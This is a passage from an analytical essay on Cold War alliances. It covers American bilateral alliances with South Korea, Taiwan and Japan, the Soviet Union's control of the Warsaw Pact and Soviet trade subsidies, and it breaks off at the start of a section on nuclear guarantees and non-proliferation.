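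These limits seem to have worked. Later that month, a Taiwanese ambassador brought Rhee a draft defence treaty. Rhee declined it, saying the two countries should aim for something more aggressive. He promised to support a Taiwanese attack on China but asked Taiwan to go first, because the American treaty constrained him. Yasuhiro Izumikawa, a political scientist at Chuo University, recounts this in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia* (2020), which uses American, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese archives.

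The way Rhee got his treaty is harder to reconcile with a plan made in Washington. In April 1953 he demanded a defence pact as a condition of accepting the armistice, and in May Eisenhower refused. On 18 June Rhee released 27,000 North Korean prisoners of war whose return the communist side had demanded, which could have wrecked the armistice talks. American officials considered arranging a coup against him, then decided to offer him the treaty. As late as July, the National Security Council still preferred a neutral, unified Korea without American troops to a divided one allied with the United States.

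Rhee's ability to cause trouble therefore gave him bargaining power. In the earlier example, the patron could refuse a guarantee and be no worse off. Rhee made refusal dangerous, so the United States gave a guarantee it had not wanted and kept command of his army to protect itself against him.

### Limits on Taiwan's use of force

Chiang had been asking for an alliance since early 1953, but Washington had put him off. In September 1954 Chinese forces began shelling the offshore islands his troops held, and the United States signed a treaty with him that December. In return, Taiwan promised not to launch large-scale attacks on the mainland without consulting Washington. The treaty also left unclear whether the United States would defend the offshore islands, so Chiang could not count on American help if he provoked a fight there. Cha adds that Washington restricted which weapons Taiwan could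 acquire, and it later used both clients' dependence to stop their nuclear weapons programmes.

The United States could discourage its Asian allies from starting a war much more easily than it could make them retreat or reconcile with an old enemy. Its control over them seems to have been narrower than Cha suggests when he describes it as nearly total. Washington asked Chiang to withdraw from Quemoy and Matsu, the main offshore islands, but he refused and then sent more troops there. Dulles called that decision "foolish" when China shelled the islands again in 1958. Rhee was just as stubborn when Eisenhower asked him in July 1954 to establish normal relations with Japan.

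Even American restraint of Rhee and Chiang is hard to measure. Neither started the war he talked about, but they might have held back anyway, because neither had much chance of winning without American help. Restraining an ally can also drive it out of an alliance, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out, but that danger was small here because neither man had another patron.

### Bases and recovery in Japan

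Cha argues that Washington wanted control over Japan in the 1950s to shape its recovery, not to stop it from starting another war, which nobody expected. Japan was the only country in Asia likely to become a great power again. American officials hoped to keep communism out and have Japanese industry drive the region's growth. A close bilateral alliance would make Japan depend on the United States for its security as it recovered.

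The 1951 security treaty between the United States and Japan was unequal. It let American forces keep their bases after the occupation and intervene to put down disturbances inside Japan, but it did not clearly oblige the United States to defend the country. The 1960 treaty added that obligation and removed the right to intervene.

However, Japan had asked for an alliance of this kind. In May 1950 the prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, secretly sent his finance minister to tell Washington that Japan would accept American bases, and would make the request itself if the Americans found it awkward to ask. Yoshida's advisers feared that American troops might suddenly leave, and wanted a treaty to bind the United States. This looks like the trade in Morrow's model, with Japan offering bases for security. But the United States still occupied Japan when Yoshida made the offer, so the choice was not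 entirely free.

### Why separate deals weaken clients

An example with invented figures shows what a patron can gain by dealing with its clients separately. Suppose a patron wants air bases in a region where three clients could each host one. One base is worth 8 to the patron, a second would add 4, and a third would add only 2, because aircraft from the first two could already reach most places. Each client values a guarantee at 6 and would lose 2 by hosting a base. The patron would lose 1 for each guarantee it gives.

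If the patron reaches agreements with two clients but not the third, it loses a base worth 2 and saves the 1 it would have spent on the guarantee, for a net loss of 1. The third client loses 6 − 2 = 4. The patron would therefore pay this client at most 1 in aid, while the client would pay up to 4 towards the patron's costs. If they split the total gain of 5 evenly, the client pays the patron 1.5 and each gains 2.5. Each of the three clients is in this position when they negotiate separately.

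If the clients negotiate together and all refuse, the patron loses bases worth 14 and saves 3, for a net loss of 11. The clients together lose 12. A deal therefore gains the two sides 23 in total, and if they split that evenly, the clients pay only 0.5 in all.

| | Separate deals | Joint deal |
|---|---|---|
| What the patron loses if talks fail | 1 per client | 11 |
| What the clients lose if talks fail | 4 each | 12 together |
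| What the clients pay in total | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The patron's gain | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| The clients' total gain | 7.5 | 11.5 |

The clients get poor terms in separate talks because the patron can replace each of them. If only one country in the region could host a base, its base would be worth 8, and under an even split the patron would pay it 1.5. The United States ended its alliance with Taiwan after recognizing the government in Beijing in 1979, without having to change its treaties with Japan or South Korea.

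The patron is also the only party in every negotiation. A client that believes the other two have signed will think its own base adds only 2, even if neither has signed and its base is worth 8. The Asian treaties were public, but a client could not easily find out what the patron was telling its neighbours in private about aid or troop withdrawals.

Client states may fail to bargain together even when they know they would gain by it. The patron can offer one client a generous payment to sign early, and the patron then needs the others less. A client would refuse such an offer only if it trusted its neighbours to refuse too, and Japan and South Korea did not even have normal diplomatic relations until 1965.

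A hub-and-spoke system also puts burdens on the patron. Its allies have no duty to defend one another, so it must be ready to protect each of them with its own forces. It must also coordinate their plans, because they do little planning together. In the example, the patron gains 4 more from separate deals than from a joint alliance, so it should prefer a joint alliance only if the clients' help to one another is worth more than 4 to it.

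### What American officials wanted

Izumikawa's archival evidence suggests that American leaders valued that help more than the advantages of dealing with each ally separately. In August 1952 the Truman administration adopted a policy of encouraging a collective security arrangement in the Pacific with Japan as an important member. In April 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Washington had put too little effort into building up the Asian allies' collective strength. That December, the same month as the treaty with Taiwan, the National Security Council set the goal of a joint defence arrangement with the Philippines, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

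The main reason was that Eisenhower wanted to limit military spending and hoped allies would supply more of the troops, particularly on land. By 1954 South Korea had 650,000 troops, while Japan said it would raise no more than 180,000.

Cha acknowledges an earlier plan, from 1950–51, for a Pacific pact joining Japan with Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines, but he calls it "window dressing". Izumikawa replies that Cha gives too little weight to American policy after the separate alliances were formed.

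The Eisenhower administration made some attempts to carry out the goal in its policy paper, and these are stronger evidence than the paper itself. It signed an aid agreement with Japan in 1954 to speed up Japanese rearmament, and it repeatedly urged Japan and South Korea to settle their differences. But it limited this pressure because it feared that too much would strengthen Japanese nationalism and neutralism. By 1959 it was asking only for "wider understandings of common purposes" among its allies.

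The archives also help explain Cha's evidence that Washington was cool towards Rhee's and Chiang's own proposals for an Asian alliance. The two men wanted an alliance that could attack communist states, and Rhee wanted to keep Japan out of it. American officials could reject that kind of alliance and still want a defensive one. Cha therefore seems right that fear of being dragged into a war shaped the terms of the alliances with South Korea and Taiwan, but probably wrong that this fear explains why there was no joint alliance.

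### Unequal partners

In *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002), Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein argue that the United States formed a multilateral alliance in Europe but bilateral ones in Asia because American officials saw Europeans as relatively equal members of a shared community, and Asians as alien and in important ways inferior. Joint institutions require governments to consult one another and accept decisions they dislike, which is easier among partners who identify with each other.

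Unlike NATO, SEATO, a pact for South-East Asia that the United States helped to found in 1954, had no unified command, and its members did not promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. American diplomats tried to avoid the name "SEATO" because it sounded too much like NATO. A Defense Department official objected that an alliance modeled on NATO would reduce American freedom of action in Asia.

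This official's reason resembles Cha's, but Hemmer and Katzenstein doubt that it is enough to explain the American choice. The United States was so much stronger than both war-damaged Europe and the new Asian states that it could have resisted losing control in either region, yet it accepted some loss of control in Europe. Cha can answer that no European ally was trying to start a war. Hatch (2022) combines the two explanations, arguing that cultural identity and political power together shaped the choice.

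Izumikawa objects that officials would not have spent years trying to create an alliance with Asians if they had felt too little in common with them to join one. This objection is strong, but it does not refute the whole identity argument. A government might want Asian troops to fight together under American command without wanting to give Asian governments an equal vote, and the plans for a joint defence arrangement do not show that the United States wanted both.

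### Reluctance to join with Japan

Many of Japan's neighbours had suffered under its rule or fought it in the Second World War. When Dulles toured the region in early 1951 as an envoy, Australia and New Zealand did not want to join a pact with Japan. Rhee refused to admit Japan to the Asian People's Anti-Communist League, which he and Chiang set up in 1954, and the United States stayed out of the league partly because of his refusal.

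But Germany was at least as unpopular with its neighbours in 1945, and NATO admitted West Germany ten years later. Hemmer and Katzenstein think similar institutions might have developed in Asia if Washington had pressed its allies there to accept Japan as hard as it pressed its European allies to accept West Germany. Some of Japan's victims were willing to ally with it. In November 1953 Chiang told Vice President Richard Nixon that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea needed a pact, and he offered to sign separate treaties with the other two if Rhee would not sit with the Japanese.

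*Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (Acharya 2005) suggests instead that Asian states shared a norm against collective defence. In Izumikawa's summary, governments that had recently escaped colonial rule saw collective defence pacts as a new form of Western control. This may help explain SEATO's weakness, but it does not fit the three north-east Asian allies. South Korea let a foreign general command its army, and Japan offered bases, so neither was refusing a joint alliance in order to protect its sovereignty from the West.

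### How one alliance discourages another

Izumikawa's own explanation is that each ally wanted an American guarantee first, because the United States could provide far more security than the allies could provide for one another. Once an ally had a firm guarantee, a neighbour's promise would add little security, while defending that neighbour in return could be a heavy burden. He calls this a negative connection, meaning that the stronger an ally's tie to the hub, the less it wants ties to the other spokes.

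Japan was the most confident of American protection and the least interested in its neighbours. In 1955 its foreign minister proposed a revised treaty under which Japan would help defend places such as Guam. When American officials asked whether the treaty would also cover the areas around Korea and Taiwan, the Japanese said no. Japanese leaders thought Korea and Taiwan were important to Japan's security, but American forces were already protecting both. Yoshida later explained that Japan was safe without a settlement with South Korea because United Nations forces were stationed there.

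Taiwan had the weakest guarantee and was the keenest on a joint alliance. It pushed harder for one in 1961, when officials in the new Kennedy administration hinted at better relations with China. Within months, Taiwan proposed a joint land force of five Asian countries under American command. South Korea's position was in between. Its survival seemed secure enough that it could refuse to ally with Japan, and its officials feared that closer ties would give the United States an excuse to leave.

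Izumikawa ranks the four governments' preferences as follows.

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint defensive alliance | Separate alliances | Joint offensive alliance |
| Japan | Separate alliances | Joint defensive alliance | Joint offensive alliance |
| South Korea | Joint offensive alliance | Separate alliances | Joint defensive alliance |
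| Taiwan | Joint offensive alliance | Joint defensive alliance | Separate alliances |

A joint alliance needs the consent of every member. Japan and South Korea preferred separate alliances with the United States to a joint defensive pact, and the United States and Japan preferred them to a joint offensive one. So the hub-and-spoke system could survive even though only Japan ranked it first.

This account fits the archives better than its rivals do, particularly the contrast between Taiwan and South Korea, which shared a hostile experience of Japan but treated it differently. However, Izumikawa drew up the rankings from the same history that they explain, and he studied only three allies. He also does not test the theory on Europe, where American guarantees should have weakened the allies' interest in one another in the same way. *'We need allies and collective security'* offers a possible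 reason for the difference between the two regions. In that theory, clients that promise to defend one another commit themselves in a way that assures the patron they will fight for the status quo. Japan would not make such a promise, and Rhee and Chiang wanted to overturn the status quo.

Whatever its origin, the system gave the United States the advantages of separate deals, and Washington could benefit from its clients' isolation without intending it. Cha says that his book does not ask whether Washington meant to build an informal empire.

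### Links between the spokes

American allies began to work together more after the Cold War, at first in small groups that usually included the United States. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) urged more "spoke-to-spoke" connections so that allies could do more in more places. *Networking hegemony* describes a change from exclusive two-party alliances to a network of overlapping defence arrangements. The links are uneven, and *A hub-and-spokes "plus" model of us alliances in the Indo-Pacific* puts Japan and Australia at the core of the system while treating South Korea's alliance as largely confined to the Korean peninsula.

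Japan has signed agreements with Australia and the Philippines that make it easier for their troops to train in Japan and for Japanese troops to train there. In 2019 South Korea decided to leave an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, then reversed its decision. In August 2023 Japan, South Korea and the United States promised to consult one another about common threats. None of these arrangements obliges one ally to defend another. Outside defence, the United States has brought several of the same countries into Pax Silica, a group concerned with AI supply chains.

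Izumikawa's theory predicts closer links among allies when they doubt American protection, and The Diplomat attributes the recent cooperation to fear of abandonment. The United States has also encouraged this cooperation to share the burden of defence, as Eisenhower did. But allies that train together could also begin to bargain jointly with the United States. Izumikawa cites the political scientist Daniel Nexon's work on the Habsburg Empire, whose rulers kept control while their territories had few ties with one another but faced revolts when such ties developed.

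In July 2025, Japan and South Korea faced similar American tariff threats but settled separately, about a week apart. Japan promised $550 billion in investment and South Korea $350 billion, each in return for a tariff rate of 15 per cent.

The hub-and-spoke system was still in place in 2026. In August, Small Wars Journal's *From Hub-and-Spokes Alliances to Operational Coalition Warfare in Northeast Asia* (2026) argued for replacing it with forces that could fight as a coalition, but credited it with preserving allied sovereignty, a more favourable judgement than Cha's "informal empire". In South Korea, the debate over the system has merged with the debate over wartime command. The American defence strategy of January 2026 said the country could take primary responsibility for deterring North Korea with more limited American support. Cha Du Hyeogn (2026) responded in *Asian NATO Urgent, Not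 OPCON Transfer* that South Korea needed a joint Asian alliance more than it needed command of its own army.

In *ROK-U.S. Wartime Operational Control Rift and the "Second Acheson Line"*, Choi Kang (2026), president of the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, criticizes his government for treating an early transfer of wartime operational control as a political decision. The title refers to a January 1950 speech in which the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea and Taiwan outside the line that the United States would defend. North Korea invaded the South five months later.

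## The Warsaw Pact as a coerced bloc

The United States signed separate treaties with its Asian allies, while the Soviet Union put its European client states into a single one. In May 1955, shortly after West Germany joined NATO, the Soviet Union signed the Warsaw Pact with Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Soviet troops invaded Hungary the following year, even though, if Cha is right that weak states can restrain a patron best through joint institutions, these seven should have been better able to restrain theirs than South Korea or Taiwan.

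### Equality on paper

The *Warsaw Pact Treaty* (1955) committed its members to respect one another's sovereignty, stay out of one another's internal affairs, and not use or threaten force. If an outsider attacked one of them in Europe, each of the others would help by whatever means it thought necessary, which is roughly what NATO's members promise. Every government had a seat on a Political Consultative Committee, and members would agree on which forces to assign to a joint command. No member, including the Soviet Union, could join an alliance whose aims conflicted with the treaty, but the treaty gave no member a defence veto like the American one in the Marshall Islands. A member could leave after twenty years if it gave a year's notice.

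Lake puts the Soviet bloc one step from empire on his scale, although the Pact would belong at the equal end if judged by this text alone.

### How Moscow exercised control

Soviet troops stayed in much of Eastern Europe after defeating Germany. They were in East Germany, Poland and Hungary throughout the Cold War, in Romania until 1958, and in Czechoslovakia from 1968. Keith Crane, an economist at the RAND Corporation, regards this military power as the main source of Soviet influence, but in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* (1988) he calls it an unwieldy tool for anything except keeping the region as a buffer.

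The joint command was Soviet in practice. The CIA's *The Soviet Union's Control of the Warsaw Pact Forces* (1983) notes that an officer from any member state could in theory become commander-in-chief or chief of staff, but only Soviet officers ever did. Each ally supplied a deputy commander, who stayed in his own capital and had little to do with the command's work. A 1969 statute left the allied armies under their own defence ministries in peacetime but let the Soviet commander issue "orders or recommendations" about their readiness for war. Allied general staffs had wanted this ambiguous wording because they disliked the idea of a foreigner putting their troops on alert.

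In 1980, every member except Romania signed a second statute, which covered wartime command. It placed nearly all the allied forces that would fight in Europe under a Soviet high command with no East European members. A month later, the signatories named the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, supreme commander. According to A. Ross Johnson's *Soviet Control of East European Military Forces*, the statute only formalized what Soviet planners had assumed since the 1950s. In a war, Soviet generals would have given orders directly to East European generals, bypassing East European governments. János Kádár, Hungary's leader, told the American ambassador that the alliance was "a single army".

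South Korea's case shows that foreign wartime command does not by itself make an alliance coercive. But in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet high command would have taken over well before any fighting began, so an allied government could have lost control of its army during a crisis it still hoped to settle. Another difference is that South Korea can negotiate openly to take command back.

Moscow also worked through the ruling communist parties and their secret police, which Soviet advisers had helped to build. Through this influence it could even decide who headed a government. In June 1953 the Soviet leaders summoned Hungary's ruler, Mátyás Rákosi, and made him hand over the post of prime minister to the more moderate Imre Nagy.

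Trade through the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (CMEA) bound the economies together. The Soviet Union was each ally's main export market and main supplier of energy and raw materials. *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe* attributes the entire fall in Hungary's GDP after 1990 to the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union.

### Hungary in 1956

In February 1956 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's rule in a speech to his party. The speech undermined the Stalinists in power across Eastern Europe. In October the Polish party chose a new leader, Władysław Gomułka, whom the Stalinists had persecuted. Moscow considered sending troops, but Gomułka convinced Khrushchev that he would remain loyal and could keep order.

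Hungary's crisis began days later but ended in a Soviet invasion. Crump (2016), in *The Multilateralisation of Soviet Bloc Security*, reconstructs the sequence from East European archives. Students demonstrated in Budapest on 22 and 23 October, and the Hungarian party leadership asked for Soviet help. The arrival of Soviet troops turned the protests into a revolt against the Soviet Union. Nagy, who had lost office in 1955, became prime minister again, and on 28 October Moscow agreed to withdraw its troops if he could regain control. On 30 October, Moscow published a declaration offering to discuss its garrisons with its allies, and Nagy announced a multi-party system. He declared Hungary neutral on 1 November, and the Soviet army invaded on 4 November. About 2,500 Hungarians died, and the new government executed Nagy in 1958.

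Crump thinks Nagy went beyond what Moscow would tolerate when he gave up the communist monopoly on power on 30 October. The Soviet declaration of that day was conditional, since it called guarding communism in Hungary a "chief and sacred duty". Many accounts treat Nagy's declaration of neutrality as the cause of the invasion, but Crump disagrees because he already had intelligence that an invasion was coming when he made it.

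The dates support her, but they do not show that Moscow cared more about communism than about the alliance. Soviet leaders could see that a freely elected Hungarian government would probably leave the Pact sooner or later. Communist rule made Hungary a dependable ally, so protecting that rule also protected the alliance.

### Czechoslovakia and limited sovereignty

In 1968 Alexander Dubček, the Czechoslovak party leader, ended censorship and began the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Having learned from Nagy's fate, he kept his country in the Pact, and he did not legalize opposition parties. But the leaders of East Germany, Poland and Bulgaria feared that the reforms would spread, and by March they favoured military intervention. Kádár, whom the Soviet invasion of Hungary had brought to power, tried to arrange a compromise but gave up in August, when he and Brezhnev concluded that Dubček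 had lost control.

Soviet, East German, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian leaders planned their response to the Prague Spring outside the Warsaw Pact. Calling it a Pact operation would have drawn attention to the treaty's ban on interference and required them to consult Romania and Albania. Crump reports that just before the invasion of Czechoslovakia on 21 August 1968, a Soviet commander replaced the Pact's own commander so that the invasion would not look like an alliance operation. The Soviet army then stayed for more than twenty years in Czechoslovakia, where it had previously had no garrison.

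Moscow gave its justification the following month, in what became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Under the doctrine, a socialist country was sovereign only as long as its policies did not endanger socialism at home or among its neighbours. Since Moscow decided what endangered socialism, it claimed the right to decide any question in any allied country. The United States' veto in the Marshall Islands is also open-ended, but it covers only defence and has a procedure for objections. No ally had signed the Brezhnev Doctrine, which was not limited to defence and had no such procedure.

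### Poland in 1980–81

In Poland, strikes in 1980 produced Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. Soviet commanders prepared to intervene. According to Johnson, they also showed that they could operate in Poland whenever they wished, without regard to the Polish army.

Moscow gave Poland a great deal of help at the same time. Soviet exports to Poland exceeded imports by only 2 million roubles in 1979, but by 810 million in 1980 and 1,117 million in 1981, and loans covered the difference. Crane finds a similar rise in Soviet deliveries to Hungary in the year after the 1956 revolt.

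The Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law in December 1981 and suppressed Solidarity with his own forces. He later said he had done so to prevent a Soviet invasion. By then the Soviet leadership had decided against sending troops, though historians dispute how much Jaruzelski knew. The threat of invasion could still influence Polish decisions after Soviet leaders had decided not to carry it out.

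### Why Romania and Albania escaped punishment

Romania defied Moscow more openly than Czechoslovakia had. It complained in 1966 that Soviet commanders were putting allied armies on alert without consulting anyone, and it refused to take part in the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. When Moscow drafted the wartime statute, Romania proposed changes that would have given national commanders more control over their forces, then refused to sign the final version. Albania sided with China in its quarrel with the Soviet Union and left the Pact in September 1968, seven years before the treaty allowed it to.

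Crump says that Soviet leaders never considered invading either country. She attributes this to their rigid communist governments, whose hold on power was never in doubt. Khrushchev could withdraw his troops from Romania in 1958 because he trusted the Romanian party to keep control without them. Their absence then made it easier for Romania to disobey.

Johnson puts more weight on geography. Poland had the largest non-Soviet army in the Pact and lay on the route to Germany, so Soviet plans for a European war depended on it. Romania was not central to those plans. Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish colonel who passed the Pact's secrets to the CIA, believed that Romania's refusal of the statute proved Poland could have refused too. Johnson doubts this because of Poland's position and the Soviet forces stationed there. Albania bordered no other Pact member and had a rival patron in China.

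There are too few cases to separate these explanations. No country in the bloc had both firm communist rule and a central military position while pursuing an independent foreign policy. But geography cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union invaded Hungary within days of the end of one-party rule there, even though Hungary was also less important than Poland to a war in Germany.

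Because of its independence, Romania had to pay the full world price for oil in Western currency, while Moscow's other allies paid less.

### What control cost Moscow

Until 1956 the Soviet Union took considerable resources from Eastern Europe. By the 1970s it seemed to be paying for its influence. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous tried to measure how much the Soviet Union lost by selling oil and raw materials to its allies below world prices and overpaying for their machinery.

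Their method compares the prices that the Soviet Union charged and paid inside the bloc with the prices in its trade with other countries. Suppose the Soviet Union sells an ally 1 billion roubles' worth of oil and buys 1 billion roubles' worth of machinery. If a rouble's worth of oil would fetch $2 on the world market and a rouble's worth of the machinery only $0.50, the Soviet Union has given up $2 billion in goods for $0.5 billion, an implicit subsidy of $1.5 billion.

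By this method, the subsidy to the six main allies rose from $2.6 billion in 1970 to $15.6 billion in 1981, in 1984 dollars. The total for 1970–84 was well over $100 billion. Marrese and Vanous concluded that Moscow was buying allegiance, and that countries that gave more allegiance received larger subsidies per person.

Crane treats their figures as an upper limit. Most of the disagreement is about machinery, because nobody knew how much less a Bulgarian lathe was worth than a West German one. The economist Raimund Dietz found that if the estimates were right, Soviet terms of trade would have improved more with Eastern Europe than with the West. This is implausible, since oil had become much more expensive and made up a larger share of Soviet exports to the West than to Eastern Europe.

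Another objection is that prices did differ, but not because Moscow was paying for loyalty. *Interpreting the Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe* (Brada, 1988) compares the CMEA to a customs union, a group of countries that favour trade with one another. Energy was relatively plentiful inside the bloc and capital was scarce, so oil was cheap there and machinery expensive. A member with factories but no oil would gain from these prices regardless of its loyalty.

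Crane tested this idea by estimating each country's subsidy from its capital per worker, the share of its energy it produced itself, and the gap between CMEA and world oil prices.

| Country | Subsidy per person, 1970–82 (Marrese and Vanous) | Subsidy predicted from resources (Crane) |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | $1,770 | $1,550 |
| Bulgaria | $1,710 | $1,570 |
| Czechoslovakia | $1,440 | $1,300 |
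| Hungary | $980 | $1,340 |
| Poland | $530 | $220 |
| Romania | $80 | $530 |

The predictions match the general pattern well, but Crane fitted his equation to the same figures it predicts, and a good match is easy to get with only six countries. Romania received much less than its resources imply, as one would expect if Moscow was also punishing disobedience.

Crane has other reasons to doubt that the subsidy was a deliberate payment. Negotiators set thousands of machinery prices one by one, so neither government could have known the total. Some East Europeans reportedly brought wine and appliances to Moscow to win over their Soviet counterparts. Between 1979 and 1981, the estimated subsidy to Poland rose by about $1.5 billion, roughly as much as those to East Germany and Czechoslovakia, although only Poland was in revolt. But Soviet loans to Poland rose sharply, so Moscow seems to have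 tried to calm the country with credit, which it could control more easily than thousands of prices.

His own explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the bloc's trading system and feared what would happen if energy prices rose too fast. From 1975 the CMEA set prices by a five-year moving average of world prices, so when the world oil price rose suddenly, the price the allies paid rose gradually. In 1980 they paid about 75 roubles a tonne for oil that would have cost 160 on the world market. Soviet leaders knew that falling living standards had set off most of the region's revolts, and suppressing another would have been expensive too. These are governance costs in Lake's sense, even if nobody in Moscow thought of them as payment for loyalty.

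### Who paid for the armies

The Soviet Union also carried the heaviest military burden. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 15 per cent of its national product on defence, while its allies spent 5 to 8 per cent, and that Moscow appeared to accept the difference. Reisinger, in *East European military expenditures in the 1970s*, shows that Moscow had not always accepted it. Romania publicly refused Soviet requests to spend more, Poland quietly let its share fall, and East Germany increased its spending dramatically.

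In Lake's American data, as in the Warsaw Pact, subordinate states tended to spend less on defense. But the Soviet Union had invaded two of its allies, so low defense spending is poor evidence that clients accept their patron's authority.

The allied armies may not have been worth much more spending anyway, because a patron can more easily compel a government to supply soldiers than make those soldiers want to fight. Johnson describes a 1988 exercise that had Polish forces fighting defensively and close to defeat, whereas earlier exercises had assumed a rapid advance into Western Europe. He reads the 1988 scenario as an admission of how demoralized those forces were.

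### Why the Soviet bloc was more hierarchical than NATO

Lake compared the two blocs to illustrate his theory that a patron seeks control when it fears opportunism and has the resources to govern. Wikisum's *Lake*, a student summary of his 1996 article, describes the comparison.

| | United States in Western Europe | Soviet Union in Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that allies would defect | Low, because they depended on American protection and money | High, because most feared the Soviet Union more than the West |
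| Burden of imposing control | High, because it would have had to turn on wartime allies across an ocean | Low at first, because its army was already there and it could extract resources |
| Result | Alliance | Informal empire |

The comparison is plausible, but its first row is partly circular. East Europeans had reasons to fear Russia before 1945, and some had welcomed Nazi Germany as a counterweight, but Soviet control gave them more reasons. When a patron governs by force, its clients become more likely to defect, and the patron must then keep using force to prevent it. Lake's theory can explain why each side began as it did, but without this feedback it can't explain why the gap between the blocs lasted after control had become a burden to Moscow.

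Alexander Wendt and Daniel Friedheim (1995) reject the assumption behind Lake's approach that a patron and client meet as separate parties who each know what they want. In *Hierarchy under anarchy*, they study East Germany as a case of informal empire, in which states are legally equal but one has authority over the other in practice. They criticize theories that assume a state determines its own interests.

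East Germany fits this argument well. It began as the Soviet occupation zone, and without Soviet support it would have had no obvious reason to exist apart from West Germany. In 1953 Soviet tanks saved its government from an uprising over higher work quotas. Almost everything its rulers wanted to preserve depended on Moscow, so they did not have to weigh whether loyalty was worth the autonomy they gave up. The argument is less convincing for Romania, whose communists also owed their power to the Soviet army but later defined national interests of their own.

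### Whether the Pact gave its members a voice

Laurien Crump, a historian at Utrecht University, disputes the view that the allies were puppets. Her book *The Warsaw Pact Reconsidered* argues that in the 1960s the Pact became a place for real consultation, where the smaller members gained freedom to act and some leverage over Moscow. The Soviet quarrel with China helped them because Moscow needed their support and could not take it for granted.

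Even in 1956, Khrushchev consulted nearly all his allies, as well as China and Yugoslavia, before invading Hungary. He wanted a more pro-Soviet politician than János Kádár to lead the new Hungarian government, but Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Tito, persuaded him to choose Kádár. Albania, the one ally he left out, complained for years. Its leader, Enver Hoxha, told a communist conference in 1960 that it made no sense to speak of an alliance unless its members made decisions together.

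This evidence shows that Moscow listened to its allies, but they often used their influence to reduce another member's autonomy. In 1968, some of them pressed Brezhnev to invade Czechoslovakia sooner than he wanted to. The statute of 1980 shows that the gains Crump describes did not extend to war. An ally could argue with Moscow about diplomacy for years and still have no part in the decision to send its army into West Germany.

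### How the bloc ended

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, at first defended the Pact in much the same terms as Brezhnev. The historian Mark Kramer dates the change to March 1989. The Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance*, an introduction to reviews of Kramer's book, describes a secret memorandum from that month that reinterpreted Soviet obligations. The Soviet Union would still defend its allies against outside attack, but it would no longer use troops to save their governments from their own people. Gorbachev got the Politburo and the Defence Council to agree to this well before any government fell, so that it would be hard to reverse in a crisis.

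Gorbachev expected a looser alliance to survive, but communist governments lost power across Eastern Europe within the year. He had hoped to keep the Pact as a political body, but the new governments refused, and they moved faster after Soviet forces killed protesters in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991. Members disbanded the Pact's military bodies early that year and dissolved the organization in July.

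Kramer's reviewers think he gives Moscow too much credit. Una Bergmane argues that Central European governments did more to decide the Pact's fate than he acknowledges, and Michael De Groot points to debt and the Soviet Union's shrinking ability to subsidize its allies. These factors explain why the bloc was in trouble, but it had also been in trouble in 1956, 1968 and 1981. The difference in 1989 was that Moscow had decided in advance not to use force.

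### An exchange under threat

In Morrow's model, giving in to a threat is a trade. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose a country values being left alone at 10, membership of the Pact at 7 and being invaded at 2. If refusing means invasion, the country will join and be 5 better off, in the same way that a robbery victim gains by handing over his wallet. But it is 3 worse off than if it had been left alone, and the threat comes from the same state that offers the protection.

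The ruling parties benefited from Soviet control, because many of them would have lost power if Moscow had left them alone. Soviet troops kept the East German party in office in 1953 and restored communist rule in Hungary in 1956. Other communist governments generally welcomed the invasion of Hungary, and Romania's was especially pleased. When Gorbachev's new policy became clear, East Germany's Erich Honecker and Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu were "aghast", as Crump puts it in her review of Kramer, which suggests that they did not see Soviet control simply as an imposition.

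For these men the alliance was a genuine exchange of autonomy for protection against their own citizens. But the Soviet Union had chosen them. Brada argues that most of the coercion took place when it installed communist governments after the war, and that it needed much less afterwards. The bargain also lasted only while a leader stayed within Moscow's limits. Soviet troops removed Nagy and Dubček, although both were lifelong communists.

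The populations got cheap energy and perhaps some safety. In 1990 even Poland's new non-communist government was slow to push for leaving the Pact, partly because it wanted Germany to confirm the Polish-German border first. But nobody had asked ordinary people whether these benefits were worth one-party rule, and in 1956, 1968 and 1980 many showed that they thought they were not. Once they could vote freely, they elected governments that left the Pact.

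Several of those governments then lobbied hard to join NATO, whose members were at first reluctant to admit them. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999 and placed forces under an American supreme commander. They were willing to trade some autonomy for protection when they could choose the patron.

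## How patrons stopped allies from building nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons have protected Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic since they joined NATO in 1999, but none of the three may build its own. Nearly every American ally accepts the same terms. This bargain has the longest record of any that exchanges protection for control over a technology, and that record includes both clients that refused and clients that gave in.

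### Protection in place of an arsenal

A nuclear guarantee is a patron's promise to defend a client state, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The client gets some of the deterrence of an arsenal without paying for one, but gives up the freedom to build one. The patron keeps the client dependent and retains control over the decision to start a nuclear war, which reduces its fear of entrapment. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that new nuclear powers, even friendly ones, would make it harder for Washington to use its military strength.

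A patron's promise to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of the patron's own cities. During the Cold War, some Europeans doubted that the United States would risk losing New York to defend Hamburg.

### Reactors in return for inspection

The United States first tried to control nuclear technology through secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy if they promised to use it peacefully and accepted inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, carries out inspections and other checks, known as safeguards.

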